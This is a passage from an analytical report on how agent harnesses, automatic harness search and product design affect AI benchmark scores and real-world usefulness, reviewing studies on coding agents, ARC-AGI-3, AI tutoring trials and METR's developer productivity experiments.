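Hu and colleagues got a different result when they moved from repairs to more open-ended work. They tested ten models from the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek families in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on three benchmarks, for 60 combinations.

On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. The pattern was less regular for the DeepSeek models. OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, helped several later models more, and added only 0.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models in between gain most because a weak model cannot make good use of a complex harness, while a strong one can often do without it.

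ProgramBench tasks are much larger. The agent receives a working program without its source code and must write a new version that behaves the same way, which often takes tens of thousands of lines. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in the OpenCode harness. On the full set of 200, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 52.5%, although it had barely helped either model on repairs.

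Results were similar on GitTaskBench, in which agents use existing software projects to complete varied tasks. The Qwen models began to benefit from OpenCode at Qwen3.6-Max, and the DeepSeek models began to benefit at V3.1.

A repair usually follows a familiar routine and changes a few functions. Developers have paid attention to such tasks for years, and Hu and colleagues think developers may have trained models on them specifically. An agent that rebuilds a whole program has to decide what to investigate, how to divide the work and when to stop testing. A complex harness can help with all of this, but the model needs some skill to use it. Cotra and Piper's expectation holds up well for these larger tasks.

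Some features of the experiment may have exaggerated the benefit. Hu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the harness may have supplied planning that the models could have done themselves. They also reduced ProgramBench's limit from 1,000 steps to 300 to save money. The lower limit could favour OpenCode, which lets a model use several tools in one step, but the two strongest models averaged only about 104 and 142 steps in mini-SWE-agent.

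An experiment on GAIA, the set of research questions for AI assistants, tested the absorption claim directly. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered his predictions before collecting any data. One was that the choice of harness would matter less for more capable models. He tested five models in three harnesses:

- ReAct, a simple loop like the one METR used.
- A design with separate planner, actor and rater roles, in which the rater can send work back for revision.
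- A design in which the model first writes a full plan without using any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points. It leaves out runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software.

| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
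| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among the Claude models, Starace's prediction held on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus was the most capable of the three and had the largest gap, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater design. Across all five models and both difficulty levels, a statistical test confirmed that the harness's effect differed between models, but not in the direction Starace predicted.

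A large gap can arise because added structure hurt the model. On the easier questions, Haiku's gap was large because its accuracy fell to about 23% when it had to write a full plan first. A weak model can write a poor plan and then follow it. Sonnet and Opus therefore had smaller gaps partly because they could cope with a harness that hurt Haiku.

The 28-point figure also calls for caution. Starace had meant to give all three harnesses the same tools, but ReAct had a web browser where the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus did about equally well in both structured designs, so much of the gap between them and ReAct could come from the different tools. Counting the faulty runs as wrong answers would cut the gap to 14 points. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, contrary to his original plan. Reasoning training is the best example of absorption, so turning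 that mode off may have made Opus need planning software that it would not otherwise have needed.

The experiment is good evidence against a general rule that stronger models depend less on their harness, but it is not good evidence that adding a separate planner and rater raises scores by 28 points. On the harder questions, Gemini gained only about 6 points from the planner-actor-rater design and GPT-5.5 about 2, and neither gain was statistically significant. As in Ramp's data, a model's developer seems to matter at least as much as its general strength.

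### What the separate components add

To separate the parts of a complex harness that help from any that do harm, Hu and colleagues started with mini-SWE-agent and added one component at a time, then combined all of them in a system they call NanoHarness. They tested each version on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with the strongest model from each family.

| Addition to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max (points) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (points) |
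|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Subagents designed for this type of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Compression of the agent's history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components together (NanoHarness) | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| For comparison, using Claude Code instead | +9.5 | +7.6 |

A subagent is a separate run of the model that does part of a job and reports back. The useful subagents studied how the original program behaved, compared its output with the copy's, and reviewed the result before submission. Hu and colleagues also tried subagents for general stages of software development, such as analysing requirements and designing the architecture, but these lowered the score while making many more tool calls. A to-do list helped both models slightly. Written guides that the agent could load when needed helped DeepSeek more than Qwen.

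The successful additions changed how the agent investigated a program. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data, the agent in mini-SWE-agent tried the original program 133 times but still missed much of what it did, and its version passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, the agent tried the original 43 times, and its version passed 68%. With calcurse, a calendar program, the agent in mini-SWE-agent investigated too little. It looked at the original only three times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it tried the original 45 times, and its version passed 75%.

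The components' gains overlapped, as they did in the pretraining experiments. The file tools and specialised subagents added 10.5 points for Qwen when measured separately, but all the components together added only 7.4. The full system included two components that lowered the score on their own, so a better selection might score higher. NanoHarness still recovered about four-fifths of Claude Code's advantage with a small set of parts. But Hu and colleagues had designed the best of those parts for this kind of task and did not test them on any other benchmark.

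Compression harmed the ProgramBench agents, but compaction was one of two changes that greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. The results probably differ because the standard ARC harness deleted old material, so a summary was better than nothing, whereas the ProgramBench agents could usually have kept more of it. Compression removed requirements and debugging notes that those agents needed later. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) supports this explanation. In its tests of four models under 176 settings, managing the history helped more as the limit on prompt length became tighter, mostly by stopping runs from failing when they reached the limit.

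### Which additions fade and which move to harder tasks

Wang's experiments also give the most direct evidence that particular components help less as models get stronger. Explicit planning made weaker models more accurate. It hardly changed the accuracy of stronger models but reduced their costs. Ready-made tools helped models that were poor at using a command line, while models that were good at it did well without them and cost much less to run. Both additions make up for a skill that developers can train into a model, and both had much less effect on accuracy once the model had that skill.

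*The Answer to the Harness Question* (2026), a post on Daniel Miessler's website, divides the contents of a harness into descriptions of what the user wants and explanations of how to do the work. Training can replace the explanations, since general methods of working apply to many users. But a model cannot learn in advance how a particular company wants timed-out requests handled. In Jain's trial, however, the brief already described what the service should do, and for Sol, adding formal specifications was an expensive repetition. Information about what the user wants is therefore useful only if the model does not already have it.

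Permissions are likely to last for a different reason. McAteer points out that if a model absorbed the rules about what it may do, nothing outside the model would enforce them. He expects the harness to become mainly a way for people to supervise agents and for agents to request decisions. Such improvements may be valuable even if they don't raise benchmark scores.

Other additions become unnecessary on familiar tasks but useful again on harder ones. Compaction does nothing for a job that fits easily within the model's context limit, and a model with a higher limit needs it only for longer jobs. Specialised subagents and structured tools probably follow the same pattern. OpenHands helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a lot with repairs that later models could handle with just a command line, and current models benefit from similar help when they rebuild whole programs. Developers may train future models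 on that work too, which should shrink those gains as well.

Engineers have a financial reason to keep some added software even after the best models no longer need it. *Fragments* (2026), a post on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, declines to predict whether harnesses will become unnecessary, but reports that they currently reduce token use and make weaker models useful. A company that wants to run a small model on its own computers may therefore still benefit from software that a frontier model doesn't need. However, added software doesn't always save money, as Sol's bill in Jain's trial shows.

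Engineers also disagree about whether a harness should grow or shrink over time. *Agent Harness Engineering*, an essay on Addy Osmani's website, recommends turning every mistake an agent makes into a permanent rule, such as never commenting out a test. It says the harness accounts for most of the gap between what models can do and what users see. McAteer instead measures progress by how much engineers can delete without losing performance. A permanent rule is sensible if it records a lasting requirement of the project, but when a new model arrives, engineers need to retest any rule that corrects a weakness of the old one, since it may by then only add to the cost.

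## Whether the gains reach harder and unfamiliar tasks

A better harness can raise a score by making the model succeed more often on tasks it already solves some of the time, which researchers have begun to call elicitation, or by letting it solve tasks it never solved before, which they call expansion. Ordinary benchmark scores, including nearly all those in the previous sections, don't separate the two.

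### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers run a system many times on each task to distinguish elicitation from expansion. Pass@1 is the share of tasks it solves on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. System A always solves one and never solves the other, so it scores 50% whether it gets one attempt or ten. System B has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so it scores 30% with one attempt. Its chance of failing a task ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so its score with ten attempts (pass@10) is about 97%. System A scores much higher with one attempt, although B can solve twice as many tasks.

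Researchers usually estimate pass@k from a larger pool of runs. If a system solved a task in c of n runs, the chance that k runs drawn from the pool include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With one success in four runs, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain no success, so the estimate for two attempts is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of these figures over all its tasks.

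A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can do that, but a person asking for legal advice usually can't. Pass@k also matters to developers who train a model on its own successful attempts, because one success on a hard task gives them a training example.

### Harnesses that a model rewrites

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of this kind, uses a system of the same name that improves harnesses automatically. The system gives a coding agent a folder for every harness tried so far, containing its code, its scores and a full record of what the model did with it. The agent searches these files for the causes of failures and writes a new harness. The system then runs the new harness on a set of practice tasks, saves the results in another folder and starts again. A typical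 search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds, and the weights of the model that does the tasks never change. In one set of experiments, the median harness scored 50.0% when the agent could read the full records, but 34.6% when it saw only the code and scores.

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 writing the harnesses. They compared each improved harness with its starting harness, and with a stronger system that used the starting harness.

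| Tasks | Model with the improved harness | Stronger system for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text: diseases, criminal charges, chemical ingredients | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| HotpotQA: questions that require facts from more than one passage | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| AppWorld: jobs carried out in simulated apps | GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning effort | The same model, high reasoning effort |

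The clearest result comes from LawBench, where the model reads the description of a case and predicts the criminal charges.

| LawBench | 1 attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, starting harness | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, improved harness | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, starting harness | 28.0% | 60% |

With one attempt, the small model in its new harness beat a model six times its size by 16 points. The large model overtook it at 11 attempts and led by 4 points at 64. The new harness mostly made the small model more consistent on cases it could already solve. With the starting harness, the small model had solved 53 cases at least once. It still solved 49 of them with the new harness, and these accounted for 21 of the 25 points it gained on a single attempt. It also solved seven cases that it had not solved with the starting harness.

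The reversal is smaller than it sounds, because the large model's final lead was only four of LawBench's 100 test cases. Part of it may also come from how the answers varied. The researchers set the models to always pick the most likely next token, and the starting harness supplied different worked examples on each attempt. A harness that settles on good examples will produce more uniform answers, so it gains less from repeated attempts even if the model's legal knowledge is the same. When Kim and colleagues made the improved harness reuse one fixed set of prepared material, its score at 64 attempts fell to 53%, no better than the starting harness.

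The disease dataset has 22 possible answers, so random guessing would find the right one within 64 attempts about 95% of the time. All three systems scored between 94% and 96%, so these scores are almost no evidence of their ability to diagnose. Answers on LawBench are much harder to guess, because it has over 200 charges and a case can involve several.

### The shortfall on hard questions

On HotpotQA and AppWorld, the improved harnesses brought the weaker systems close to the stronger ones overall, and sometimes above them, but the results differed on hard tasks. On hard HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B reached 70.7% in 128 attempts with the starting harness and between 70.7% and 73.2% with the improved ones, while Qwen3-32B reached 78.0%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 41 questions, which would mean that the improved harnesses added at most one correct answer and the larger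 model was two or three ahead.

A single comparison like this is unreliable because the numbers are small, but Kim and colleagues checked it in two other ways. They tested all 40 harnesses from one search, including those that Meta-Harness had rejected, and none matched the larger model on the hard questions at any number of attempts. They then repeated the search with more hard questions among the practice tasks. The new harness raised the single-attempt score from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost equal to the larger model's 59.5%. The model succeeded on hard questions more often, but at 128 attempts it solved no more of them than before.

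The hard AppWorld tasks are better evidence that harnesses can expand what a model can solve. The improved harnesses raised the share solved within 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. High reasoning effort also reached 92.1%, so letting the model think for longer could have achieved the same result. HotpotQA also provides some evidence of expansion. With a harness improved by Kim and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B solved 89.0% of all the questions within 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for GPT-OSS-120B with the starting harness. A better harness can therefore sometimes let a small model solve more questions than a much larger one, even when both get many attempts.

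### Why acting leaves more room than reading

On one HotpotQA question, an improved harness let the model succeed at a task it had consistently failed. The model had to identify the producer of the film *Blow Out*, George Litto, and then find a passage about him. The starting harness allowed two searches, but the second only restated the question. It never retrieved the passage about Litto in 128 attempts, and the model reported that the sources didn't mention the producer. The improved harness used the second search to look up the name it had just found. It retrieved the passage in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

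More attempts would not have helped while the harness kept sending the wrong query. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, explain why with the question "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" An agent has to search for the director's name before it can search for the director's nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent can't get to the second, however many times it starts again. They therefore measure success against two limits, the number of attempts and the number of steps allowed in each attempt.

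When a model classifies a fixed text, the harness can present the text better, choose more useful examples or tidy up the answer, but the facts in the text are the same on every attempt. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so a better harness can lead it to a document, an error message or a game level that it would otherwise never have reached and that the model may already be able to handle.

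Zhai and colleagues also tested whether training lets an agent solve questions it couldn't solve before. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to search, then gave the original and trained models 64 attempts at each question. On questions that needed two dependent searches, the trained model solved 81 out of 100, compared with 77 for the original. They describe the improvement as specific to such questions, but the net gain was also four on questions where the two searches were independent. The logical argument that training helps with dependent searches is therefore stronger than the evidence from this experiment. The experiment also changed the model's weights rather than its harness.

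The effect is larger in games. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own memory, tools and instructions while they played each ARC-AGI-3 game. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5%, compared with 43.3% when it could only refine its play in a fixed harness with the same budget of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1% to 38.2%. On one game, Terra went from 11.8% to 100%, and none of its other setups came close to that score. The agents had written tools to compare successive screens and track routes. Because these harnesses were fitted to the game being played, the experiment shows how much an agent can gain by adapting to a new task, but not whether the resulting software would help with another one.

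### One instruction on three benchmarks

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested whether gains carry over to other tasks by making a very small change to an agent's instructions. The agent, built on Codex, was originally instructed to "Continue working until you have completed your task." In the new version, it was instructed to continue only while it was confident and, if it met a problem or was unsure, to "stop and report it back to me before taking further action".

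A simple script answered the reports, which nobody read. It reminded the agent of its goal, suggested rereading the task description if necessary, and told it to continue. The agent's tools and the rest of its software stayed the same. The new instruction raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort.

| Model and reasoning effort | Original instruction | "Stop and report" | Change in cost |
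|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | +52% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | +25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | +2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | +17% |

Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3, so these games don't show whether it carries over to other tasks. Better evidence comes from AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths with keys, rivers and pits, which he did not use to choose the wording. The instruction raised the score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, and lowered it by 0.2 in the other. It also raised the cost by 7% to 40%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

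Rodionov could not tell whether the agent did better because it stopped to reconsider or because it did more computation. Extra computation seems unlikely to explain the 6.5-point gain that cost only 2% more, but each average comes from three rounds of the games, and he ran no comparison at equal cost.

Software written for one benchmark helped much more on that benchmark. Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 agent sorts its observations by level and attempt, has the model keep a written account of how the game works, and uses a script to handle restarts. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, it scored 53.2%, compared with 34.9% for the general agent with the new instruction, but cost more than four times as much. Rodionov's agent had no extra information about the rules. Most of the gain available on these games therefore came from procedures that would have to be redesigned for a different kind of task.

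### Harness changes tested on unseen games

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) asked models to design their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. Each model wrote a harness from a nearly empty project, used it to play five development games, and revised the code after reading the records of play. It then played and revised once more. The researchers tested all three versions on those five games and on 20 held-out games that the models had not used for revision. They ran this process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, producing 27 harnesses and 2,025 single-game evaluations.

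The two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but by only 2.8 on the held-out ones (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). On the held-out games, 15 of the 27 harnesses improved and 12 got worse. The two groups of games had produced similar scores before the revisions, so the models had probably fitted some of their changes to the games they had seen.

The changes may still have shifted the average score, because the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 6.5 points or more. Some individual effects were large. When Lehmann and Vahdati retested three harnesses, they confirmed a gain of about 31 points in one and a loss of about 17 in another. One model's revisions cut the cost of a game from $31 to $7 but also halved the score.

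The models were also poor at leaving good code alone. They were free to keep the existing version, yet all 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines. When the researchers instead picked whichever of the three versions had done best on the development games, the held-out gain rose to 4.5 points (interval 0.8 to 8.7). They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but it is easy to apply and any careful engineer would do something like it.

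### Changes that carry over and changes that break things

Other evidence on automatic improvement is also mixed. Lee and colleagues reported that a harness found by Meta-Harness averaged 73.1% on nine new classification datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best earlier method. When Kim and colleagues tried their own harness on three of those datasets, it scored 6 to 11 points lower than the starting harness at 64 attempts. From the code, they concluded that the likely reason was how the harness chose its instructions. It chose them by the number and length of the possible labels, and sometimes picked a version that allowed several labels at once. That version suited criminal charges, but the harness also used it for banking enquiries that each required exactly one label. As a result, it gave two labels to an enquiry from a customer who needed a new card and mentioned living in the United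 States.

Wang and colleagues developed harnesses on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, used 10 more to choose the best one, and tested it on another 34. On those 34 tasks, the average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after this process.

Stricter methods have done better. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) limited how many changes each new version could contain, rejected code that mentioned particular tasks or answers, and removed additions that no longer helped enough to justify keeping them. Their harnesses gained roughly 2 to 5 points on five benchmarks that the search had not used. For example, one developed on legal work also helped with other kinds of office work.

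Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, explain why a change can fix many failures and still lower the score. If p is the original success rate, r is the share of failures that the new harness fixes, and q is the share of successes that it breaks, then

change in score = (1 − p) × r − p × q

They developed harnesses for a DeepSeek model on 100 programming tasks and tested them on a separate benchmark, where the original harness scored 73.2%. Meta-Harness fixed about 47% of the original harness's failures but failed about 23% of the tasks it had solved, for a net loss of 4.1 percentage points. Their own method fixed about 49% of the failures and lost 13% of the successes, for a net gain of 3.2 points. Some of these changes are due to chance, since an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, but chance affects both methods. Because the two methods fixed failures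 at about the same rate, nearly all the difference between them came from how often they failed tasks the original harness had solved.

Under this formula, strong systems are harder to improve. If an agent already succeeds 95% of the time, a harness that fixes half of its failures gains 2.5 points, but breaking about 2.6% of the successes cancels that gain. The range of practice tasks also matters. The DeepSeek harness lost 3.2 points when the researchers developed it on 25 tasks and gained 3.2 when they used 100. Five games may have been too few for Lehmann and Vahdati's models to learn which changes were generally useful.

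### When a gain counts as capability

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition would include nearly every problem, because a model that chooses its words partly at random has some tiny chance of producing almost any answer. In practice researchers stop at 64 or 128 attempts, and the result depends on where they stop. Suppose a harness raises the chance of solving a task from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. In an experiment with 64 attempts, the task would almost certainly look newly solvable, though under the literal definition the model could already solve it. The difference between expanding the boundary and making success more likely within it is therefore a matter of degree.

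Lehmann and Vahdati treat the model and harness as a single system to be measured. On that view, the system that found the passage about George Litto had gained a capability, because the earlier system could not answer the question at all. Someone interested only in the model could reply that Qwen3-8B was always able to search for a name and just needed to be asked. Both descriptions are accurate, and as with the ARC-AGI-3 scores, the choice between them depends on whether the aim is to judge the finished product or the model alone.

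Compute-equivalent gain also depends on the number of attempts. On LawBench, a better harness improved performance more than switching to a model six times as large when each system had one attempt, but less when each had 64. Estimates of how much training a harness replaces should therefore include the assumed number of attempts, but few published estimates do.

Making an agent more reliable at steps it can already do can still let it complete long tasks that are, for practical purposes, new to it. At the 99% reliability per step discussed earlier, an agent finishes only about 37% of 100-step tasks. If a better harness raises per-step reliability to 99.9%, the agent finishes about 90% of them. For 1,000-step tasks, the same improvement raises its chance of success from about 1 in 23,000 to more than 1 in 3.

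## Whether product changes make AI more useful to the people who use it

How useful an AI system is depends on how many people use it, how often they use it, and how much it improves what they do. High benchmark scores don't guarantee any of these, and a system can become more useful while its scores stay the same. A product change can affect one of the three without affecting the others.

### ChatGPT and InstructGPT

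Before November 2022, anyone with an OpenAI account could use InstructGPT in the company's "playground", a web page with settings for how random the output should be, how strongly to discourage repetition, and what text should make the model stop. Experts find such settings useful, but Planned Obsolescence describes them as intimidating for an ordinary consumer. ChatGPT replaced them with a box for typing a message. InstructGPT had mostly attracted a small community of researchers, while ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users within about two months.

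Cotra and Piper consider the underlying technology basically the same and attribute the difference to presentation, user experience and marketing. As McAteer points out, the original ChatGPT also lacked the tools, search and reasoning that later made agents useful, so these did not contribute to its success.

The case is strong evidence about adoption. If a new interface brings in a thousand times as many people and each gets the same help as before, the total benefit grows a thousandfold, even if benchmark scores don't change. But the case is poor evidence that the interface made the system more capable. A count of users doesn't measure what they accomplished, and a researcher using the playground could already get similar answers.

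OpenAI changed the price and the model's training along with the interface. ChatGPT was free, while playground users paid for the text they generated once they had used up a trial allowance. OpenAI had trained the new model on conversations as well as single instructions, which made it better suited to follow-up questions. Publicity then grew as users posted their exchanges online and news coverage brought in more users.

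How much credit incremental engineering deserves depends on which explanation is right. Training on conversations is an incremental improvement, but it changes the model, so some of the credit would move from the interface to light fine-tuning. Making the product free is not engineering. Publicity can spread a product quickly, but people still had to find the answers worth sharing, and they would hardly have done so if the same chat box had contained GPT-2. Because OpenAI made these changes together, we can't tell from the number of users how much each one contributed. A free playground, or a chat window that charged by the word, would have helped to separate their effects.

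### A tutor that students seldom used

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied students who had not chosen to use an AI tool, unlike the people who came to ChatGPT because they wanted to try it. Their two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning service Khan Academy. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and withholds the answers. In each school, they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily sessions for students who were behind in mathematics. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in most schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

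The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, whereas the best one-on-one human tutoring raises them by a third of a standard deviation or more. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a higher estimate of 0.14 for students who take part for a full year. Both figures measure the effect of the entire programme, not the AI tutor alone. An hour of practice raised scores about as much as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without the AI tutor, so the tutor may have contributed nothing.

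This may be because students made little use of Khanmigo. In message records from the second year, 96% of 563 students sent it at least one message, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days. The median student asked for its help or replied to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

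Students in the trial originally had to click to open the tutor, but Khan Academy made it open by default from 29 January 2026. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, including after mistakes. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised test, it could have missed a small effect, but removing the click clearly produced nothing like the response to ChatGPT.

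The difference probably lies in what was stopping people. The playground's controls put off people who wanted to use a language model. In the Tennessee schools, the software was free and teachers had set aside time for it, but students rarely chose to ask for help. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way. LA School Report describes similarly low use of another AI tutoring programme, which expected two 30-minute sessions a week. Students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

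A more forceful design can change how students practise. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly gave more than 6,000 students practice software with or without an AI tutor. Some also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, which gave them a reason to understand their mistakes. The tutor made students more likely to get the next answer right after a mistake, though they took longer to reach it. A week later, among students with the three-in-a-row rule, those who had the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on one type of question they had practised. This gain was only marginally significant, so the effect on practice is much better established than the effect on learning.

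### The improvement in coding agents

Around Christmas 2025, software engineers noticed that coding agents had become much better at finishing work. McAteer quotes Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the Transformer, as saying in a podcast interview the following June that the change felt like a "big jump" but was hard to attribute. The harness had changed, post-training had changed a little, and companies had released new pretrained models.

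McAteer thinks models and their harnesses improved together until the models were reliable enough for the independence that Auto-GPT had given them too early. He also mentions that engineers may simply have finally had time over the holidays to try the newest agents with the newest models.

Even complete performance records might not show how much each improvement contributed. If a task has 20 steps, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error would complete 36% of its tasks. If a better harness, further post-training and a new pretrained model each removed a third of the remaining errors, the first would raise the completion rate to 51%, the second to 64% and the third to 74%. All three are equally effective at removing errors, but whichever comes first appears to add 15 percentage points and whichever comes last only 10.

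Researchers could learn more by running the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses. That would show how the agents' own performance changed, but not how much engineers gained from learning to work with them.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because much of the evidence is personal impressions. According to Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, Kaiser has become ten times more productive in his own research with Codex. He knows the technology unusually well, but experienced programmers have badly misjudged how much time AI saves them.

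### Timing developers with and without AI

The best evidence of such misjudgement comes from a randomised trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that took about two hours on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

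Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Time that AI saves in one activity can be lost to others. In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and review it. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to its code.

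The developers also had a lot of knowledge that the AI lacked. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions, some of them unwritten. In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write code that did the main job, but they tended to leave out documentation, tests or the required formatting. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works could count such an attempt as a success, even though the developer would still have to finish it.

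Incremental engineering could help with some of this. A harness can check formatting and reject work without tests, but it can't easily supply knowledge that nobody has written down. Becker and colleagues thought that better prompts, a better harness or fine-tuning on a project might save time. Their trial compared working with and without AI, so it can't show how much a better product would have helped. Cursor already let its agent search and edit files and run commands, so even a fairly complete set of tools did not guarantee a benefit.

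In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with AI having no effect on how long tasks took in either group.

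METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some would not join the study, although lower pay may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

For example, a developer might have nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withheld the tenth task, the experiment would show no saving.

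Developers also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The experiment can't show whether better harnesses or better models produced the improvement.

Saving time also doesn't necessarily make someone's work more valuable. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but gain little if the chart was hardly worth making. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

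The median survey respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times a year later. Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, so the increase fits the impression that coding agents improved over the winter but doesn't confirm it. METR's first trial measured a slowdown around March 2025, though in a different group of developers.

METR has reasons to think some answers were too high. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The respondents may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

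### Finished freelance projects

A direct way to measure practical usefulness is to give an AI system a paid job and ask whether a client would accept the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this with 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Each project came with the original instructions and files, and the work a professional had produced from them. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours. Three people judged each AI submission, and it passed if a majority thought a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's work.

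The table gives results from the original paper, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date of results | System | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
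| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best result rose from about 6 of the 240 projects to about 99 in little more than a year. This is a large practical improvement because a client may have no use for an animation or floor plan that is only nearly right.

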